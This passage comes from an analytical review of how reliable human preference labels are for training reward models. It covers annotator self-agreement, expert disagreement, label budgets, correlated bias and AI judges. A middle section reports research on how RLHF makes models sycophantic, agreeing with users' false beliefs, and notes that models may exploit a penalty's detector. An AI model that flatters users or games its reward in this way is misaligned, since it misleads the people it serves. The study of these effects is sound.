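If the odds were the same for every pair, self-agreement of 68 per cent would imply an 80/20 split between the two options, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The interval of 57 to 79 per cent corresponds to splits from 69/31 to 88/12. This interval is too narrow, because ten people supplied all 75 comparisons and one erratic participant could account for several of the changed answers. People would also agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time if they had firm preferences on 36 per cent of pairs and chose at random on the rest.

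Every pair in the retest had a preferred response the first time, so an answer of "about the same" on the repeat counts as a change, which lowers measured self-agreement. In the full study, 18 per cent of judgements were ties. If ties were as common on the repeats, they would make up 13 or 14 of the 24 changes, leaving 10 or 11 reversals of preference. But strong preferences were more common in the retest (61 per cent) than among the untied judgements in the full study (43 per cent). Adjusting for that difference lowers self-agreement to about 65 per cent.

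These participants judged answers to their own questions, so they can't have misjudged what another user wanted. But their needs may have changed. One participant asked about a presentation due the next afternoon, and might well want a different answer three days later.

The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and tested their reward models only on the strong ones. Strong preferences are probably steadier, but the retest only weakly supports that decision, because the gap of 15 percentage points is uncertain by about 22 points either way. The researchers also describe their best model's accuracy, 72.8 per cent, as approaching the 73.9 per cent retest rate. As with agreement between annotators, that rate isn't necessarily an upper limit on a model's accuracy. If it came from annotators choosing one response 85 per cent of the time and the other 15 per cent, a model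 that always predicted the more frequent choice could be right 85 per cent of the time.

The retest can't show how much of the disagreement in the early RLHF projects came from instability, because the pairs aren't comparable. In those projects, different people agreed with each other on 63 to 77 per cent of pairs. In the retest, 32 per cent of choices changed when the same person repeated them. If that rate applied to the early projects, instability would explain 32 of the 37 points of disagreement in Anthropic's project and more than all of the 27 points among InstructGPT's annotators, which is impossible. To separate instability from differences between people, a study needs both repeated judgements and several annotators.

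### Repeats and colleagues in one study

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how far annotators agreed with themselves and with each other, though the annotators rated similarity instead of stating a preference. Eight people scored pairs of AI responses from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical), with three people scoring each pair. They rated overall similarity first, and similarity of meaning and of form a day later. In each round, each annotator saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items after the first and with the sides swapped.

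| What annotators rated | Same score on repeat | Two annotators within one point | Krippendorff's alpha between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.61 |

No repeated rating changed by more than one point, while two different annotators were at least two points apart on 16 to 22 per cent of comparisons. Squared differences give a rough upper limit on how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from their own inconsistency. For overall similarity, eight of the 24 repeated ratings changed by one point, so the average squared change was 0.33. Two annotators differed by at least two points on 21.9 per cent of comparisons, so their average squared difference was at least 0.219 × 4 = 0.88. Inconsistency therefore accounts for at most 38 per cent of the disagreement about overall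 similarity. The limit is 28 per cent for meaning and 39 per cent for form.

Each row has 24 repeats, so those limits could easily be wrong by a third or more. Annotators also saw the repeats later in the same session, so some may have remembered their earlier scores. Inattention is unlikely to explain the disagreements, because when annotators were shown two identical responses without being told, they gave the top score 46 times out of 48.

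The repeated similarity judgments seem more consistent than the preferences retested after three days, but the two studies count changes differently. The preference retest counted a move from "A slightly better" to "about the same" as a disagreement, though it is only one step on a five-point scale. The longer delay and the type of question may also contribute, since similarity judgments depend less than preferences on what a person happens to want that day.

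### When the task changes

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students from a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data, half from its helpfulness set and half from its harmlessness set. Two students labelled each pair, each using two formats at different times, with the items reshuffled. In one format, they rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better one was a little or much better. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

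To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the ratings into choices by checking which response had scored higher. In the middle column of figures below, two labels count as compatible unless one favours A and the other B.

| Who and how | Same label | Compatible labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
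| One person, choosing and rating | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

Changing the format altered the exact label about as often as changing the person did, but it reversed the preference somewhat less often. A student who judged the same pair in both formats contradicted her own choice on 12 per cent of pairs, while two students who both used the direct-choice format contradicted each other on 19 per cent.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. They may, but the study has no repeat in the same format for comparison. A student who would change 40 per cent of her labels if she chose twice in the same format would produce the same 60 per cent agreement. This seems plausible, because participants in the three-day retest changed 32 per cent of their choices with the format held constant, although they were different people judging different pairs.

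The same gap affects their claim that very few pairs are ambiguous in every format. They called an item ambiguous when its two annotators' scores differed by at least three points, as they did for 13 per cent of the paired comparisons and about 10 per cent of the single ratings. The overlap between the two lists of ambiguous items was only 0.25, and they conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

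Two annotators are too few to show that. Suppose half of all pairs are contentious, and two annotators have a one-in-four chance of disagreeing this strongly on a contentious pair, whichever format they use. Each format would then flag 12.5 per cent of pairs, and only a quarter of the pairs on one list would appear on the other, which matches the observed overlap even though format has no effect in this example.

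They also pooled the labels from both formats, which hardly changed agreement. Alpha was 0.44 for the direct choices alone and 0.45 for all four labels on each pair. They take this as a sign that the formats don't complement each other, but alpha describes the reliability of a single label, so adding more labels of similar quality shouldn't raise it. An average of four labels would still be more reliable than an average of two, about 0.77 against 0.61 if the four were independent readings of one quantity. The four labels aren't quite independent, because each student supplied two of them.

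Across these 720 pairs, people agreed with each other no more on direct choices than on scores. This matters to developers because many reward-modelling projects collect choices on the assumption that people find them easier to make reliably.

### Psychiatrists who disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professional training makes annotators agree more closely. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities such as empathy, correctness and potential harm. They had a detailed rubric and, before rating, spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences.

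The annotators' intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities they rated. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor. The pooled correlation for all eight was 0.27, so differences between responses accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in individual ratings.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", or how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. She later explained that she gave high marks only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Their average scores were 2.13 and 3.82 respectively. Momentary inattention can't explain a gap of 1.7 points over 360 responses, and the different standards they described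 in interviews are a plausible reason for it.

Some of the other evidence for principled disagreement is weaker than the paper suggests. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 for boundaries to 96 per cent of the items that the more generous one gave a 4, which Jafari and colleagues present as a sign of fundamentally different standards. But she gave a 2 to 92 per cent of all items, so knowing her colleague's score hardly helps to predict hers.

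Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the paper describes as worse than chance, with one expert scoring high when the others scored low. But alpha can also fall below zero without anyone reversing anyone else's ranking, if each psychiatrist keeps to her own part of the scale. Two scores for the same response always come from different psychiatrists, while two scores drawn from the whole dataset sometimes come from the same one, so scores for the same response would differ more than scores drawn at random. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive.

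Jafari and colleagues also argue that the strictest psychiatrist followed one coherent philosophy, because she gave the lowest scores for quality and the highest for harm (4.7 to 4.8). They interpret a high harm score as more harm, but their description of the method defines 5 as the best score on every attribute. If she used the scale that way, she rated the responses safer than the other two experts did, which would fit a single philosophy less well.

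The paper reports that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous topics. The average deviation was 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for responses that might punish behaviour linked to attention-deficit disorder (p ≈ 0.02). These were the second-highest and lowest averages among ten risk categories. A comparison between opposite ends of a ranking tends to look significant, and the difference of 0.14 points is small.

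It is hard to judge how much of this would carry over to preference labels. A psychiatrist who gives almost every response a 2 for boundaries would probably call most pairs a tie on that quality, and her severity would cancel when she compared two responses on overall merit. The study's intraclass correlations count severity as error, so they exaggerate the problem for pairwise data. Disagreement over which responses are better would remain, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we can't tell how much of it comes from lasting differences of view and how much from instability in each psychiatrist's ratings.

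It also doesn't cleanly separate differences between people from ambiguity in the task. The rubric allowed both readings of "boundaries". The experts would have agreed almost perfectly on a narrower item, such as whether the response states that it comes from an AI, without changing their philosophies. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, since one expert would have to abandon her position. That is right for the question of what an AI ought to say, but splitting the item would at least show how much of the disagreement is about that question.

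### One truth or several?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a model that includes all of these sources, and a test for whether annotators are aiming at one correct answer. In the basic version, annotator i's tendency to label item j correctly on occasion t is

tendency = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j covers features that make the item hard for everybody, ρ_i covers the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ_ijt covers anything temporary, such as tiredness. A logistic curve converts their sum into a probability. If the true label may differ between annotators, μ_j + δ_ij replaces μ_j, where δ_ij is annotator i's lasting interpretation of item j.

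In their example, two people mark remarks as offensive or not. One always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other never does, which is a difference in δ. Both consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly misses it in "Whatever you say, boss", which falls under ρ. In the earlier slider example, ρ corresponds to an annotator's general lean, δ to her particular view of a pair, and σ to the variation between repeats. The difficulty term β is new, but labels alone can't separate it from μ, because both belong to the item and only their sum affects how annotators label it.

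Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. A label could therefore count as an error either because it differed from the label with the most support in the group or because its own author later rejected its explanation. The table gives the standard deviation from each source, in log-odds.

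| Source | Error against the group's answer | Error against one's own later view |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| "Trials" | 0.22 | not estimated |

When an error meant departing from the group's answer, some items had far more errors than others. When it meant departing from the annotator's own answer, error rates varied a great deal between annotators but hardly at all between items. Part of this contrast comes from the definitions, since an item on which four people disagree will always produce departures from the group's answer.

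The two trials in the "trials" row are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which also takes into account whether the annotator later accepted her own explanation. Nobody labelled an item twice, so the row doesn't measure instability. Another headline result, that ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error, follows partly from how ambiguity was defined. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the measure of ambiguity comes from the same disagreements it is used to predict.

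The annotators' later views give some evidence of their self-consistency. After two months, a typical annotator rejected about 7 per cent of her own explanations. An annotator one standard deviation more consistent would reject about 2 per cent, and one less consistent by the same amount would reject about 21 per cent. These rates are lower than the 32 per cent of choices that changed in the three-day retest, but an annotator can choose differently on a retest and still find her earlier reasoning sensible.

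To test whether people share one truth or have several, they use all the later judgements, including those on other people's labels. A logistic model predicts whether a judge will accept a label based on who wrote it, who is judging it, which item it concerns, and the particular pairing of writer and judge. If items account for much more of the variance than the other factors, people share one truth and some items are hard. If writers and writer–judge pairings account for most of it instead, people have their own truths. The results below also include the unexplained variation, which has a fixed variance of 3.29 in every logistic model.

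| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 21% |
| Item | 0.94 | 17% |
| Author–judge combination | 0.23 | 4% |
| Author | 0.02 | under 1% |
| Unexplained | 3.29 | 58% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data are closer to individual truths. Their rule doesn't support that, because the item variance is about four times the variance of the author–judge combinations, and authors account for little of the variance. The judge variance is slightly larger than the item variance, so items don't dominate either. But the judge variance shows only that some of the four judges approved more explanations than others, which reflects differences in strictness rather than interpretation.

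The effect of the author–judge combination also has a simpler explanation. Four authors and four judges make 16 combinations, and in four of these people judged their own labels. If people tend to accept their own reasoning, the model will show an effect of the combination even when no two annotators share an outlook. Leaving out those four combinations would show how much of the effect remains. Chew and colleagues warn that two annotators might also agree because they use the same shortcut or have similar expertise.

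A more basic limit is that the test measures whether people agree in general, whereas δ concerns a particular person's view of a particular item. Disagreement about particular items ends up in the unexplained 58 per cent, together with momentary slips. The design would suit preference labels well. Annotators could write reasons for some of their choices and later judge a shuffled set of reasons, including their own. Adding a second, blind choice on the same pairs would let an analyst divide up the unexplained share.

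None of these studies had several annotators choose between the same responses twice in the same format, so nobody can yet compare the sizes of instability, lasting differences between annotators and format effects in preference labels. Instability is probably substantial, given the retest and the changed scores in PRISM and PluriHarms. Lasting differences between people were clearly larger than instability when people rated similarity. The effect of format is the least certain of the three, because the only comparison here does not separate it from instability.

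### More items or more annotators?

How much extra labels help depends on the kind of disagreement. In the study of emoji summaries, Sadab and Sakhawat divided the variation in the ratings among its sources. Differences in annotators' overall generosity accounted for 29.1 per cent, and particular annotators' reactions to particular sentences for 22.9 per cent. A residual of 32.6 per cent mixes annotators' inconsistency with themselves and finer disagreements, since nobody rated anything twice. Measured against a separate total that includes variation between the AI models, the choice of model accounted for 0.7 per cent.

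This evaluation used ratings, and preference labels would avoid some of these problems. When a person compares two summaries of the same sentence, her generosity and her reaction to the sentence affect both equally, so 52 per cent of the variation would cancel, but the variation from her opinion of one model's style compared with another's would remain.

Because of that remaining disagreement, more sentences couldn't make up for having only three annotators. By the study's optimistic estimates, unlimited sentences would raise the reliability of the ranking only from 0.34 to about 0.35. A reliability of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and 0.9 would take 70.

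In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget between the number of items, N, and the number of labels on each item, K. They simulated two AI models, one whose answers followed the human answers exactly and one with some random noise added, and checked how large N × K must be for a test to tell them apart. They based the simulated human answers on patterns in five real datasets on toxicity, offensiveness, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs.

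On every dataset, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough for at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten labels per item. Researchers commonly collect three to five labels per item, a practice that Pandita and colleagues trace to research on training machine-learning models, not on evaluating them.

Their simulation treated the labels on each item as unrelated to those on other items. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), resampled real annotators and kept each person's labels together across items. This made the tests less sensitive. On a chatbot-safety dataset in which 123 people had rated all 350 conversations, a comparison with 5,000 labels gave a p-value of 0.045 instead of 0.019. On a set of social media comments, which the same annotators had labelled in batches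 of 20, the number of labels needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

The best split also depended on what the test measured. These are the smallest sufficient budgets among those they tried, with annotators kept together, and the number of labels per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget:

| Dataset | What the models had to match | Budget | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
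| Chatbot safety | The most popular answer | 5,000 | 40 |
| Chatbot safety | The full spread of answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | The most popular answer | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | The full spread of answers | 1,000 | 20 |

So the best number of labels per item was one in one case and 100, the most tried, in another. Using 100 labels per item corresponds to a test of only ten conversations, which might be enough in a simulation, where the weaker model is worse by the same amount of noise on every item. Real models tend to differ on some topics and not on others, and a developer needs many items to find out where. In both studies the simulated models also answered each item K times, so a large K gave better estimates of the models' behavior as well as the annotators'.

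### Why training may need a different split

Neither of the studies by Pandita and colleagues trained a model on the labels, and what suits an evaluation may not suit a training set. The earlier slider example shows why. Its variance between pairs was 400, and everything else in a single label added up to 600. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 labels, each from a different annotator, and wants to know either the average preference over all pairs of this kind or the preference on each particular pair. The standard uncertainties, in slider points, are:

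| Labels per pair | Number of pairs | Average over all pairs | One particular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.1 | 7.7 |

The average is most precise with one label per pair, because labeling a new pair averages out both the differences between pairs and the errors in the labels, while relabeling an old pair averages out only the errors. Training an ordinary reward model also averages errors across pairs, so on this argument a developer should prefer new pairs to repeated ones, as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly did in their early projects. A test that compares a model's answer with the human answer on each item needs precision in the last column.

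This is arithmetic about a simple average, not an experiment with reward models, and it assumes a different annotator for every label. If five people label all 1,000 pairs, their general leanings and shared habits don't average out, and the developer faces the same limit as the emoji study. A training set therefore needs many annotators, even if only one labels each pair.

Some methods, including Dawid–Skene and the pairwise calibrated ensembles, need several labels per pair. A developer who wants the model to reflect how people are divided has a similar need, as does an evaluator who measures the full spread of answers.

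With only one label per pair, a developer also can't measure how consistent the annotators were. A developer with 10,000 labels could use 9,000 on separate pairs and reserve 1,000 for an experiment in which five annotators from a pool of 50 each judge 100 pairs twice, a few days apart. The 500 repeated choices would give an estimate of self-agreement to within about four percentage points either way, compared with eleven in the three-day retest. Because the annotators would judge the same pairs, the developer could also estimate how much of their disagreement with each other remains after accounting for their inconsistency with themselves.

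## Whether shared bias survives averaging

Repeated labels from several annotators would not reveal an error they all share. Suppose every annotator independently picks the longer of two responses 90 per cent of the time, whatever the responses contain. Any two annotators will then agree on 82 per cent of pairs, more often than in any of the early RLHF projects, and an annotator who labels the same pairs twice will agree with herself equally often. These labels are good by the usual checks, but they record little except length. More labels would not help in this case, and in less extreme cases their benefit depends on how the annotators' errors are related.

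### Correlated errors

Suppose n labels each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two labels have correlation r. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r] = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

If r is zero, this is σ²/n, the rule for independent errors. Otherwise the last term shrinks as the developer adds labels, but rσ² remains. With 1,000 labels and r = 0.05 the bracket is about 51, so the average is only as precise as one of about 20 independent labels. No number of labels can be worth more than 1/r independent ones, which here is also 20. For a response that 60 per cent of people prefer, the standard uncertainty of the observed share, in percentage points, is:

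| Labels | Independent errors | r = 0.05 | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 18.7 | 7 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 20 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 is equivalent to a single error, with a standard deviation of 11 points, shared by every label in the project. The vendor differences in the worked budget, 2.5 points, correspond to a correlation of only 0.0026. At that correlation, no number of labels can give more precision than about 390 independent ones.

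Errors are most likely to correlate within groups, such as annotators who work for the same vendor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, averaging 1,000 annotators in five groups of 200 reduces error only as much as averaging 48 independent annotators. By the same formula, 50 groups of 20 would be equivalent to about 345 independent annotators. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

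Spreading the work over more groups only helps if the groups err in different directions. If annotators everywhere lean the same way, the average has a constant bias, even when their errors are otherwise independent. In another of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, a condition that affects a fifth of the labels raises the preference for one kind of response by 15 points. The overall share moves by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, whatever the correlation. If the true share is 50 per cent, 1,000 independent labels will give about 53 ± 3, and 100,000 will give 53.0 ± 0.3, a range that excludes the true share.

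### Position, length and agreement with the user

Developers can keep a bias towards the first or second response from building up by showing the responses in random order. Each response then benefits from the bias half the time, and the remaining random error averages out. Random order does not reduce a bias towards long or agreeable answers, because a response's length and opinions are the same in either position.

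Some evidence suggests that people have no shared bias towards either position. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), with positions randomised, people chose the second response almost exactly 50 per cent of the time. This is informative only if the annotators saw the responses in that random order, because shuffling them afterwards would produce a rate of about 50 per cent regardless of any bias. Individual annotators could also have opposite biases that cancel out.

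A lopsided split between responses A and B doesn't prove that annotators favour a position. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 15 annotators compared responses in seven languages. Excluding ties, they chose response A in 58 to 64 per cent of judgements on every criterion except safety. A fixed order that tended to put the better models first would produce the same figures.

Length bias is easier to suspect than to establish. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on AI responses, lists a response's length, style, opening and speed among the possible influences on votes. It treats many such effects as human tendencies, not annotation errors. AI judges seem to favour length more than people do. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve, and ten chose the longer response more often than the annotators did.

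Earlier, in 2024, Sharma and colleagues reported that people comparing responses were more likely to prefer those that matched a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Later work built on this finding with a more detailed account of how this bias could spread.

### From biased labels to a sycophantic model

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this bias from the labels to the trained model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds "I think the answer is Yes".

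The bias arises in pairs where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. B is the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, averaged over these pairs. If 62 per cent prefer agreement on every pair, B is about 0.5. B measures deference to whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a debate, and balancing the prompts between the two sides doesn't remove it.

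The reward model then learns the bias. With unlimited labels and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the average reward for agreeing exceeds the average for correcting by B. If preferences don't quite follow the model, the gap falls short of B by at most ε/[δ(1 − δ)], where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities on these pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.22, so if B is 0.5, the gap is still at least 0.28.

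B can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose they win 60 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time on the remaining tenth, where the agreeing responses are absurd. They win 54 per cent overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

Training comes last. In the idealised version, it multiplies the probability of each response by e^(t × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number t is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting point is weaker. With A = 1 for an agreeing response and A = 0 for a correcting one,

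change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(t × reward)) / average of e^(t × reward)

The covariance and the average are both over the starting model's responses, so sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when agreement and the exponential of reward are positively correlated among those responses. For small t, the condition is that agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the others.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 40 per cent of the time, and agreeing responses all score 0.5 more than correcting ones. At t = 1 the weights are 0.4 × e^0.5 = 0.66 for agreeing and 0.6 for correcting, so the agreement rate rises to 52 per cent. At t = 4 it reaches 83 per cent, although only 62 per cent of annotators preferred agreement. A starting model that never agreed with the false belief would not change.

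Stronger training gives more influence to the highest scores, which can turn an increase in sycophancy into a decrease. Suppose agreeing responses all score 1, while correcting responses score 0 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise. Agreement has the higher average reward, and sycophancy rises at t = 0.5. At t = 1 it falls, because the few corrections that score 3 now have enough influence to offset the many that score 0.

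Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false premise in the prompt. They derive the smallest penalty that returns the agreement rate to its starting level, and prove that the resulting model is the closest possible to the ordinary trained one. In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 40 per cent. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the model had before RLHF. The developer also needs a program that can recognise agreement and false premises, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. The correction is so far only theoretical, though Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

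Their experiments test the link from reward to behaviour. They had language models answer factual questions that included a user's opinion or challenge, writing 64 responses that backed the user and 64 that corrected them. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then had another model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

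This doesn't show that annotators caused the tilt, because the experiments didn't measure B in any set of labels. A small reward model that hasn't learned whether muscle turns into fat can't reliably reward the correction, even if its annotators did. Style may also contribute, because the researchers instructed the model not to acknowledge in agreeing responses that the user might be wrong, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. On most prompts, the reward favoured correction.

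Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when annotators label responses to their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, because people who wrote a prompt are more likely to share its misconception. A developer could test this by having both the prompt's writer and someone else label the same pairs.

### A hypothesis about annotators' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators' state of mind may be another source of shared bias. They argue that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and validate the user's feelings unconditionally. Colleagues who work under the same strain could all shift in the same direction.

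There is no direct evidence for this hypothesis. The documented cases of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. It isn't known how often these workers also supply preference labels, or whether strain changes their choices. The clearest of the paper's five predictions is that an annotator's preference for validating responses grows with her exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires work histories that only vendors and developers hold.

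The proposed audit instead tests models on 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and collects at least five responses per prompt from each model. Software then measures features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how much it validates compared with how much it redirects the user towards help. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be pronounced on the distressing prompts and near normal on the neutral ones.

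A planned pilot would compare three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it can show whether the measures work but not whether annotators' state had any effect. GPT-4o, an AI model, supplied the preference ratings for Tulu's new comparisons, so the pilot would give especially indirect evidence about people. A developer could test the effect more directly by randomly assigning annotators to a block of either distressing or neutral prompts, then having both groups label the same pairs. Such an experiment would need ethical review.

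### Tests that expose a shared bias

Accuracy on held-out labels can't reveal a shared bias if the same annotators supplied the test set. Asking annotators to confirm their choices may not help either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their preferences. A better test is to change one feature of a comparison and check whether the choice changes.

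Averaging can reduce position bias if the order of the outputs varies. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), an early example that included human annotators, drew 15 random pairs of outputs for each of 25 instructions and used each pair in both orders, making 750 comparisons in total. Averaging the two orders removes a constant position bias from each pair, whereas randomizing the order removes it only on average over many pairs.

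Length calls for edited responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes two sets, made for testing AI judges but equally usable with people. In 50 pairs, a response competes with a padded version that adds no new facts. In 25 others, a full answer competes with the same answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. The combination of results separates a taste for length from a taste for quality:

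| What the judge follows | Padded against original | Full against cut |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Prefers padded | Prefers full |
| Quality | No preference, or prefers original | Prefers full |
| Neither | No preference | No preference |

With one label on each of 50 pairs, the share choosing the padded version is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the test would detect only a large bias. An easier check is to look at ordinary pairs of similar length. If a new model wins 60 per cent of all comparisons but 51 per cent of those between responses of nearly equal length, most of its lead depends on length or on whatever the extra words contain.

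Planted errors can measure annotators' deference to the user if the two responses, one correct and one containing the error, stay fixed and only the prompt changes. Half the annotators see a neutral question, and half see the same question from a user who suggests the wrong answer. Suppose 20 per cent choose the wrong answer when the question is neutral and 32 per cent choose it when the user suggests it. The 12-point difference is the effect of the user's opinion, while the 20 per cent reflects slips and misconceptions. With 400 labels on each version, the difference would be uncertain by about 6 points either way.

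Expert checks need an independent standard too, because experts can share a bias. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one into *JudgmentBench* by having Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practising attorneys then made 1,530 pairwise choices. Individual choices matched the intended order 66.9 per cent of the time, but the rankings from all the choices on a task had an average correlation of 0.91 with that order. Averaging evidently removed much of the error, so most of the error can't have been a shared preference for the worse work. A preference for longer work could produce the same agreement if the better versions were longer, so such a set should include pairs whose better version is shorter.

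Scoring specific qualities separately can also uncover what an overall preference doesn't show. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers to clinical cases, the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, and preference scores were negatively associated with scores on safety-critical qualities.

### AI judges as instruments

Many developers now have AI models compare responses, partly because models are cheap and don't tire. A model can give almost the same judgments every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak language model, three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

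| Judge | Same score all three times | Average score minus human average | Correlation with human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | +23.0 | 0.275 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | +9.5 | 0.340 |

Averaging the three runs would change almost nothing, because they barely differ. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would correct the scores' upward bias but not their ranking of the answers. The human scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, far higher than in most studies of open-ended responses, possibly because GPT-2's failures are obvious.

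Not all AI judges are so repeatable. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on a set of chatbot comparisons. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of comparisons. Switching off the random sampling of words makes a judge repeat itself, but it didn't make the judges more accurate. On a test of whether summaries were faithful to their sources, Qwen's accuracy was 79.4 per cent for an average single run, 79.2 per cent without sampling and 80.6 per cent for the majority of three runs. Taking the majority removed some random error, but much more error remained.

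Position bias differs from judge to judge. In the study with randomised positions, all three AI judges favoured the second response, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60 per cent of the time. In a small test for *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) showed AI judges each pair in both orders. Across 27 runs, the winner changed with the order for between 8 and 84 per cent of items, with a median of 40. Some of those changes may have been random, since one judge chose the first text 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

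A panel of judges can average out such differences but not the errors its members share. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how well judges predicted human choices, using a score that gives equal weight to A, B and ties. Their best single judge scored 49.4, a vote of the top five scored 48.9 and a vote of all twelve scored 45.7. Shared errors would explain why voting did not help, although the weaker judges also lowered the votes' scores.

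Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found a clearer shared bias in a related task, rating how hateful social media comments are. They placed nine AI models on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person, so an average of the nine would too. The models also agreed well on a question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76), even though in their ratings a higher option among the five didn't reliably mean a more violent comment.

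Each of these comparisons measures the AI judge's error as its distance from human answers, so any bias in those answers becomes part of the standard. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question that standard in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 AI models and themselves as the three human coders. Recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and models and people disagreed over many of the same texts. Clearer coding rules raised agreement among both.

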